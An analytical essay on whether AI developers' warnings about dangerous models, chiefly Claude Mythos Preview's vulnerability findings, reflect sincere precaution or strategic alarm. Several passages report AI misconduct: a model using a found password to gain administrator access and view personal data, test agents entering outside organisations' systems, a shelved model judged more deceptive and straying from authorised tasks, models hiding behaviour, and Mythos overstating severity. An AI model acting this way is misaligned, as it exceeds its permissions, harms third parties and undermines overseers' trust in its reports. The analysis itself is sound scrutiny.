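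The common reply that curl had few flaws left to find is only part of the explanation. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, so the easy ones were gone. But after the team had dealt with the Mythos report, AISLE (2026) found six more vulnerabilities in curl. SecurityWeek reports that the next release fixed 18, all of low or medium severity. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that AISLE found another six in August, within days of Stenberg saying that Mythos and an OpenAI tool could find no more. AISLE has an obvious interest in this comparison, but curl's developers decide which reports count as vulnerabilities.

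The results for Firefox were the opposite. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found while testing Mythos Preview on the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser. A browser is much larger than curl and has to handle hostile web pages, so there are far more places to look for flaws. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw.

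The Firefox figures don't show how much of the increase came from the model. A company that receives a famous new tool and free credits will probably search harder. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about a wider increase in reports of severe flaws from 21 large organisations. These reports rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search rose too. If a team finds 20 flaws by spending $10,000 on an old model and 200 by spending $100,000 on a new one, it has found ten times as many flaws but paid the same $500 for each.

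### How many of the findings were real

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published at least some of the false-alarm figures that Schneier and Lie had asked for. According to its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the model had reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that about one in eleven was a false alarm. Another copy of the model had already filtered the reports, so this isn't the rate for the model's raw output. But the filtered rate is more useful to a defender, who only has to read the reports that pass the filter.

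The severity ratings held up less well.

| When | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors, on 198 reports | 89% had the same severity as the model gave |
| May | Mostly outside firms, on 1,752 findings rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were real and high or critical |
| About September | The software's maintainers, on published findings | The model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3% |

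The last row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an audit of Anthropic's public list of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Maintainers may have their own reasons to call a flaw in their software minor. But XBOW had also noticed that Mythos Preview exaggerates the importance of its findings, so part of the overstatement seems to have come from the model. Anthropic then repeated the model's ratings in its announcements.

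By then, Anthropic claimed that 91.4% of the checked findings were real, which Garrity also doubted. Of the 2,736 findings on the list, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, while maintainers had fixed only 202. This comparison is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks, because the withdrawn findings are 9% of the list, close to the 8.6% false-alarm rate that Anthropic's figure implies. Withdrawing a mistaken report can also be quicker than repairing a real flaw. However, 2,096 of the findings were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and if maintainers reject many of those, the true rate will turn out lower. Garrity also found discrepancies that are harder to excuse. Anthropic's summary page, for example, counted more than twice as many repaired flaws (421) as its detailed list.

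### What happened to the head start

Anthropic had a better argument for withholding its model than OpenAI had for GPT-2, because it gave the model to people who could use the delay to fix security flaws. Mozilla did, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software often couldn't keep up. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Stenberg's team was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, from people using various AI tools.

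Restricting access to Mythos Preview was becoming less useful. Within ten days of its launch, OpenAI announced that it would also keep GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public. Schneier and Lie joked that OpenAI didn't want to be outdone. The timing could reflect OpenAI copying a successful publicity campaign, or the two companies reaching similar ability at about the same time. GPT-5.5, which the public could use, soon came close to the early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

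On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class. On June 9 it released one, as Fable 5 for customers, with high-risk requests rerouted to a less capable model, and as Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Anthropic had promised a general release "in the near future" in the May post, so its new safeguards were probably well advanced when it wrote that no company had them. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

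Rivals caught up sooner than Anthropic expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with Mythos's abilities would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra about four months later, and the version it reserved for defensive work scored 100% on ExploitBench. Open-weight models are harder to restrict, and Provos's experience with GLM 5.1 suggests that they can already do some of the searching for flaws. Provos thinks refusals mostly hinder honest researchers. When he tried to prove how serious a new flaw he had found was, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed two steps of a seven-step exploit plan and then refused to continue, an obstacle that an attacker with an uncensored model wouldn't face.

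The harm so far has been smaller than people feared in April. Sceptics pointed out in June that the release of GPT-5.5 hadn't led to a catastrophe. The best-known incidents of the summer, including the attack on Hugging Face, began when developers lost control of models during their own tests. Restricting customers' access doesn't prevent such accidents. It may have prevented other attacks, but nobody can know how many.

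### Which claims held up

Anthropic's claim about exploits has held up best. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models available in April at turning a known flaw into a working attack, and the evidence comes from several teams using different methods.

The claim of thousands of severe flaws was probably true too, although Anthropic didn't have enough evidence for it in April. If 90.6% of the 6,202 open-source findings rated high or critical are real, and the ratings are as inflated as the maintainers' judgements suggest, roughly 3,000 of the findings are severe flaws. This estimate holds only if the checked findings are typical of the rest.

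Anthropic hasn't shown that Mythos Preview was equally far ahead at finding flaws. XBOW's test suggests a real improvement, but public models could find some of the flaws Anthropic showcased with a well-organised search, and AISLE's system found flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. Critics overstated their case when they concluded from this that the danger was only marketing, because most of their tests didn't require the models to build a working exploit. Anthropic also overstated its case by presenting projected totals and the model's severity ratings as established facts. Its warning was most accurate about poorly defended networks, which AISI showed the model could attack, and least certain about well-defended ones, which AISI hadn't tested.

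## Tests for telling sincere precaution from strategic alarm

Outside checks showed how accurate Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were, but not why the company restricted the model. Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives directly, so they have to look for behaviour that is more likely from a sincere developer than from one stirring up alarm. Suppose 80% of sincere developers would share their evidence with outsiders, and so would 40% of alarmist ones. If a developer shares its evidence, an outsider who started at even odds should move to two to one in favour of sincerity, or about 67%. Passing three independent tests of that strength would raise the odds to eight to one, or 89%. In practice the tests aren't fully independent, because a company with good publicity advisers can learn to pass several at once.

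### What the developer gave up

One test is whether the warning was costly to the company that gave it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI and describes four kinds. A developer ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It incurs a sunk cost when it pays in advance for something such as a testing laboratory. It incurs instalment costs when it accepts a continuing burden, such as regular checks on its systems. It incurs a reducible cost when it pays at the start but may earn the money back, as when research into how models work leads to a better product.

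Commitments carried out in stages should most worry a developer that is bluffing about danger, because when it agrees to inspections in January it can't know what the inspectors will find in June. Funding research that might pay for itself is weaker evidence of sincerity, since a company that saw no danger might fund it anyway.

CSET compares OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude, and treats the delay as the more convincing signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so this judgment favored a competitor. The delay looks very expensive in hindsight, because ChatGPT came out first and made OpenAI famous. But few people foresaw ChatGPT's success, and a signal is evidence only of what the company expected to lose. CSET also cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies and governments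 may count costs differently.

The test can mislead when outsiders don't know what the developer would have earned. Withholding Mythos Preview, for example, cost less than it appeared to because computing power was scarce. The test is also hard to apply to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because a company that cared only about sales might have done the same. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, and customers don't want a model like that. OpenAI also kept selling its existing models and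 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which limited the loss.

### Letting outsiders look

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, desks and internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories the two defined beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs in one. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

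METR's favourable findings are more believable because Anthropic can't veto its reviews. Suppose METR writes ten reviews and three are critical. If Anthropic could block those three, the public would see seven favourable reviews and couldn't tell whether any others existed. METR had already published criticism before the new arrangement. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating AI research.

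Redactions can still make a finding impossible to check, as happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR did most of this work before the October announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

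When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company couldn't supply the missing information because it might speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial reason is plausible, but the same redactions could hide an exaggeration, and readers have to rely on METR's word that they don't.

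METR has some reasons to be lenient with developers. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed that project, for example by letting companies drop out quietly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. METR meets the first condition, but it can't do this kind of work unless developers give it access.

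Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's main report on GPT-2 and is now at Hugging Face, pointed out on the day of the announcement that evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods as well as access, and may need a model's weights to repeat a test. For the November assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

### What the company says in private

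If a company is exaggerating, its internal documents should be less alarming than its public ones. Outsiders can rarely compare the two, but METR's access made it possible in one case. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

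The private version was slightly more worrying than the public one, the opposite of what strategic alarm would produce. The difference mattered because it concerned Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

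Private statements can also mislead. Executives know that a court or a journalist may read their emails, and Anthropic knew that METR would read the private report. A company may also have good reasons to withhold something from the public. If the public and private versions match, that shows people inside the company believe the claim, but they could all be relying on the same faulty test.

### Alexander's evidence of sincerity

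Alexander gives three reasons to reject the theory that AI companies raise alarm for profit. He argues that such a plot would be foolish, that experts with no company ties are as worried as company staff, and that the companies' leaders held their views before they had companies. His main evidence about the experts is the 2024 survey in which more than half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also cites people who left the companies. Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in 2023 and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

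This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies made up the fear. It's less clear that the two groups are equally worried. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower disaster within a fixed period, whereas the survey question also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. The staff who speak up may therefore be more worried than most academics, perhaps because worried people are more eager to join Anthropic. The outsiders also aren't entirely independent. Hinton worked for Google for a decade, and academics learn much of what they know about the newest models from the companies' publications.

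The leaders' early statements also support Alexander. Amodei was debating superintelligence in 2013. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about many organisations developing powerful AI and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" His September 2026 proposal for developers to slow down together is close to what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no lead to protect. The evidence is less clear for Sam Altman of OpenAI. In a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he proposed a new AI laboratory to Elon Musk that May, so he may already have had one in mind when he wrote the post.

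The arguments about experts and leaders both concern AI in general, and neither shows that a particular finding is accurate. Geologists agree that California will have another great earthquake, but that doesn't make one company's forecast for next month correct. Researchers surveyed in 2024 couldn't have had an opinion about Mythos Preview, which didn't exist yet. Hubinger separates the two questions in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, saying that staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, but also that the risk from current models remains low.

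A long-held fear can make honest overstatement more likely. Someone who has expected dangerous AI since 2013 may be quick to see it in an ambiguous test result, much as the ape researchers were quick to see language. Alexander isn't a neutral judge either, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI may wipe out humanity. His lack of neutrality doesn't weaken the survey or the dated records, because anyone can check them.

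### Results that don't frighten anyone

A developer trying to cause alarm has most reason to hide the tests in which its model failed to do anything dangerous. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was bad at replicating itself, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview couldn't break into a Linux machine from outside. Publishing these results counts in the companies' favour. A caveat is weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, and acknowledges that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The caveat is honest, but many readers will remember only the eightfold figure. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

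The test can also mislead because admitting a few weaknesses makes a seller seem trustworthy, as in the experiment with cigarette advertisements. Outsiders can't tell how many failed tests a company left out, either. A developer could solve this by publishing a list of its tests, and the result that would count as dangerous in each, before running them. Readers would then notice if a result was missing.

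### Rules that bind the speaker

A company that asks for rules should be willing to obey them. Anthropic passed this test when it endorsed California's SB 53, which covers it, and did worse when it offered Congress a bill that made its own models hard to block. Another weakness of the test is that a company can change its voluntary rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds and safeguards, used to commit it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In the third version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, citing a "collective action problem". It also said in June 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

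The explanation may be right, because a company that pauses alone could let a less careful developer take the lead. But a promise to pause is easy to make if its condition is unlikely to be met. The American civil liberties group CDT (2025) raised a related concern about companies' promises to publish safety information. More capable models may bring in more revenue, so a company may have a stronger reason to break such a promise if keeping it would delay a release.

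### Lifting the restriction

If a company restricts a model for a stated reason, it should lift the restriction when that reason no longer applies. OpenAI published GPT-2 after nine months without strong evidence of misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with new safeguards.

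Lifting the restriction fits the stated reason, a lack of safeguards, but it also fits a company that had enough publicity or saw OpenAI catching up. A continued restriction is just as hard to interpret, because the danger may have lasted or the company may have found that customers pay more for something exclusive. Outsiders can learn more if the developer says at the start what would make it lift the restriction. Neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in April 2026 did this with any precision.

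### What Anthropic told investors

The State of AI, a website, argues that talking about extinction did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped it stand out, but that a prospectus is different because the company can be liable for what it contains. Anthropic's prospectus appeared on October 26, 2026, and the company sold shares to the public in November. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

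The prospectus broadly matches the public warnings but is less specific.

| Subject | Public warning | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei puts the chance at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Agents out of control | A swarm could seize the whole internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention" |
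| Models in tests | In July, three models had entered real organisations' systems | Four models had done so |
| Watching the models | Developers need time for safety work | Models are getting better at hiding their behaviour, so measuring alignment may get harder |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes a warning that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic therefore warned investors as well as the public that AI was dangerous. This is some evidence of sincerity, but weaker than a company's legal liability for its prospectus would suggest, because investors can sue over an omitted risk but rarely sue over an exaggerated one. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include extinction even if they thought it absurd.

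Statements about what has already happened are better evidence than predictions. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. The ruling gives companies a strong reason to report real incidents accurately. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. The company also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That statement makes the incidents less frightening, and Anthropic could be sued if it were false.

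Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This limits the comparison, because a prospectus is written to inform investors and need not include a danger that would kill other people without hurting the share price.

### Whom the law punishes

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency was reportedly drafting orders for documents and testimony, and it plans to ask METR for information. It hasn't said which products it is examining.

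The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its agents run in an isolated system, but they have internet access. The hospital bought something less safe than promised, so the FTC has a straightforward case. But if the developer falsely says that its model might be able to attack hospitals, most customers lose nothing, and some may decide not to buy.

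The FTC could act against a false danger claim that served as advertising. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of selling a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. A developer that charged extra for a model by falsely claiming it could break into any bank would be making the same kind of claim. But a statement that the developer "cannot rule out" a danger would be very hard to prove false. American law also strongly protects what companies say to legislators, so a rival harmed by a rule based on an exaggerated warning would have little chance of compensation.

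As written, California's SB 53 is more even-handed. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". This covers overstating risk as well as understating it, but not reasonable statements made in good faith. But the penalty of up to $1 million is small for such companies, and the state would have to prove that the company was unreasonable rather than merely cautious.

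State-level lawsuits against AI developers have concerned harm that the developers allegedly failed to prevent. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety tests. *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026) predicted that a Florida lawsuit against OpenAI would lead others to file similar suits if it survived early motions to dismiss. No regulator or plaintiff appears to have sued an AI developer for exaggerating a danger.

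The law punishes false claims of safety more readily than false alarms, mainly because people injured as a result can sue. Legal exposure is therefore a much better test of reassuring statements than of alarming ones. The FTC's plan to question METR could make developers more reluctant to admit evaluators, since anything an evaluator sees may reach a regulator. A company that still admits them gives stronger evidence of its sincerity than before.

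### Five announcements compared

| Test | GPT-2 | Espionage report | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up money or advantage | Little, as it wasn't for sale | Little | Some, though chips were scarce | Some, for a month or more | Not known |
| Let outsiders see the evidence | Partly, after the announcement | Only unnamed partners | Yes, widely | No public sign of it | Only the government |
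| Same message in private | Broadly, in a 2016 email | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Leaders held the view before the money | Amodei did | Amodei did | Amodei did | Altman, only just | As for each company |
| Published results that reduce the alarm | Yes | Yes, Claude's errors | Yes, but false alarms came late | Few results of any kind | Said there was no immediate threat |
| Backed rules that bind it | Only proposed norms | Yes, SB 53 | Yes, but weak ones | An accord without penalties | Promised safeguards |
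| Lifted the restriction when the reason ended | Yes | No restriction | Partly, adding safeguards | Released a successor | Too early to tell |
| Risked a penalty for exaggerating | Hardly | Yes, in sworn testimony | Slightly, under SB 53 | Slightly, under SB 53 | Slightly, under SB 53 |

The GPT-2 warning looks fairly sincere by these tests, although OpenAI's implied forecast of imminent harm was wrong. The espionage report looks less sincere, but later attacks made its central claim more believable. Logan Graham's sworn statement to Congress about the Chinese Communist Party shows the same difference between sincerity and accuracy. It went beyond the published evidence, but his oath is good evidence that he believed it, because perjury law punishes only statements that the witness knows to be false.

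Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was weak advertising for OpenAI, because customers learned that a new model was deceptive. But the timing helped the company, since the news came a day before Altman signed the White House accord and while OpenAI was asking to be trusted to police itself. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. To judge that claim, an outsider would need to see the test results and know whether earlier models had passed the same tests.

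The cryptography findings are the hardest to assess. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, the companies announced no pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings, that they were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks, and that the public faced no immediate threat.

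That reassurance counts against strategic alarm, and the NSA's request suggests that experts took the findings seriously. But the agency might also want to keep useful weaknesses to itself, and holding a secret that worries the NSA makes the companies look impressive. If a weakness lets them read encrypted messages, they could prove it without revealing the method by decrypting a random message that an independent cryptographer had encrypted. This wouldn't work for a weakness that is still theoretical. Cutting the work of breaking a code from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹¹⁰ would be an important discovery, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40 million years to break it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research, since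 other countries and laboratories may find the same things.

### Testing the accusers

People who accuse a company of exaggeration usually lose nothing by it. They withhold no product, and a remark such as "marketing guff" is an opinion that no court could find false. Marc Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and Uljan Sharka runs a competitor of the companies he called liars, so both gain if people believe them. Neither showed outsiders any private evidence. Andreessen also fails the test of supporting rules that bind one's own companies, because he opposes rules that could bind companies his firm partly owns.

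Yann LeCun does better when judged by how long he has held his views. In 2019, four years before Meta released its Llama models, he co-wrote an essay in *Scientific American* called "Don't Fear the Terminator". In 2015, Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both men already had senior jobs at technology companies, but neither was yet defending open weights against regulation. They probably mean what they say, as Amodei does. But LeCun and Amodei can't both be right about the risk of extinction, so the age and sincerity of their beliefs can't settle which of them is right.

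The security vendors who tested Anthropic's claims gave outsiders more to check. AISLE sells a rival way of finding flaws, but it published the embarrassing false alarms that models raised on code that had already been fixed, and curl's developers judged the flaws it reported to them. XBOW praised Mythos Preview's skill but concluded that customers also need live testing, which XBOW sells. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had no competing product, and he reported both the bugs Mythos found and its false alarms. Of the three, he had the least reason to slant his results, but they cover one unusually well-inspected program, so they are little evidence of what the model could find elsewhere.

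## Whether developers overstate or understate more often

A company's behaviour can suggest whether one warning was sincere, but not how often developers misjudge danger or in which direction. To find that out, someone would have to collect many developer claims, chosen regardless of how famous they became, and compare each with a later independent result. Nobody appears to have done this for dangerous capability findings. The available evidence consists of forecasts, ordinary benchmark scores, repeated tests and accidents.

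### What would count as an answer

The collection would have to include reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, because a statement in a system card that a model is below a capability threshold is also a claim about danger. Reassuring claims are probably far more common than alarming ones, so comparing the number of errors may give a different answer from comparing error rates. Suppose developers make 90 reassuring claims and 10 alarming ones, and 9 of the reassuring claims and 5 of the alarming ones are wrong. Understatement is then more frequent, by 9 cases to 5, but an alarming claim is five times as likely to be wrong.

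The independent result can also be wrong. If an outsider gets a model to do something its developer said it couldn't do, the developer underestimated it. But if an outsider fails to reproduce an alarming result, the developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have used a weaker version of the model or given up too early.

Academic tests often have this weakness. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time. The typical paper's models trailed the best by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was about a third as large in the few papers that stated when the tests took place. Despite the lag, roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Anyone who checked developers' alarms against this literature would therefore judge too many of them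 false.

### Why famous cases mislead

GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview are famous because their developers raised an alarm, but developers can't announce dangers they missed or never tested for. Suppose developers overstate the danger of ten models and understate it for ten others. If outsiders investigate nine of the overstated cases but only two of the understated ones, the public record will contain nine overstatements and two understatements, even though the two errors were equally common.

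Fame can also make understatement look more common than it is. A missed danger becomes famous if it ends in an accident, while a warning that a developer "cannot rule out" some danger may never be disproved, even if it is overstated.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) chooses claims by fame, grading what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code. A reader could easily conclude from this sample that AI executives exaggerate wildly.

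### Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, came close to the opposite conclusion after comparing a wider mix of forecasts with 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected far too little progress. AI experts had also expected too little, but their forecasts were closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In Todd's view, anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

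Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

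The ledger and Todd disagree partly because they score lateness differently. A prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss in the ledger but a small error for Todd. The forecast *AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress, though not wildly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. At the revised pace, a step they expected to take 12 months would take 16.

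Todd assessed forecasts of AI progress, not reports of test results. His findings make it less likely that executives invented the pace of progress, but they don't show that any model could do what its system card claimed. They are also weak evidence about harm, which may lag well behind ability, as it did after GPT-2. Todd chose the forecasts himself, though he scrutinized his own too.

### Scores that developers want to be high

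The closest available study, SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), covers ordinary abilities such as science and programming rather than dangerous ones. It compared developers' own benchmark scores with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 pairs of scores, the developers' were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 6.6. American and Chinese developers did not clearly differ.

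Epoch AI found a much smaller gap when it compared one model from each of eight developers on a single set of hard science questions. The published scores were higher in six cases and lower in two, and averaged only 0.7 points above Epoch's. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. (For Mistral, Epoch used another tester's score that the company had endorsed.)

SPAR's larger figure, an average gap of 5 points, calls for some caution. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* mentions 27 methodological problems and describes a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Even a real gap of 5 points doesn't necessarily mean that developers exaggerate, because they usually test their models with the best settings, while outsiders often use standard ones.

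Developers want high scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, which can bias reported results upward. On tests for dangerous capabilities, that bias could be smaller or reversed, because a high score can force a developer to delay a release or pay for safeguards.

### Tests that find too little

On several danger tests, the score a developer published was much lower than one that outsiders obtained or that the developer later calculated.

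| Test | Developer's published score | Higher score | Source of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test of one kind of memory flaw | 0.05 | 1.00 | Google's security researchers |
| Meta's test of harder memory flaws | 0.24 | 0.76 | Google's security researchers |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR, in an earlier test |
| Google DeepMind's test on AI research tasks | 0.15 | 0.72 | Google DeepMind itself |

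Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, raised the top scores on Meta's tests by designing a better system of tools around the models. AI Lab Watch collected the other two examples. DeepMind's score rose because the company recalculated it to allow several attempts instead of one. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why its own were so much lower.

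A score that is too low doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they would meaningfully affect the search for software flaws. AI Lab Watch agrees that the model Meta tested wasn't dangerous, but says Meta's tests were too weak to show it. It also calls its own examples cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that large understatements happen, but not how often.

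Limited computing time is a more general reason for low scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models that were allowed to work for much longer than usual, measured in tokens. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Extra time hardly helped on medical questions or programming, so short tests don't always understate ability. But newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, so a test with a fixed budget can miss more of their ability each year.

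These high scores show what a patient, well-funded user could get from a model. The institute also counted a task as solved if any of the model's attempts succeeded, and on the hacking tasks it told the model when an attempt had worked. That feedback is fairly realistic, because a hacker can tell when a break-in succeeds.

Developers publish some results late or not at all. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog. It said on September 14, 11 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for the model, including one on loss of control. A developer may withhold an assessment to hide a bad result, or the assessment may just be late. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), an interviewee from a for-profit company described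 developers as hesitant to highlight risks, which is some evidence that not every omission is an oversight.

### Incidents that companies noticed late

In 2026 developers discovered that agents they were testing had entered outside organisations' systems, sometimes months earlier. The companies had overlooked actions their models had already taken, which is different from a low test score.

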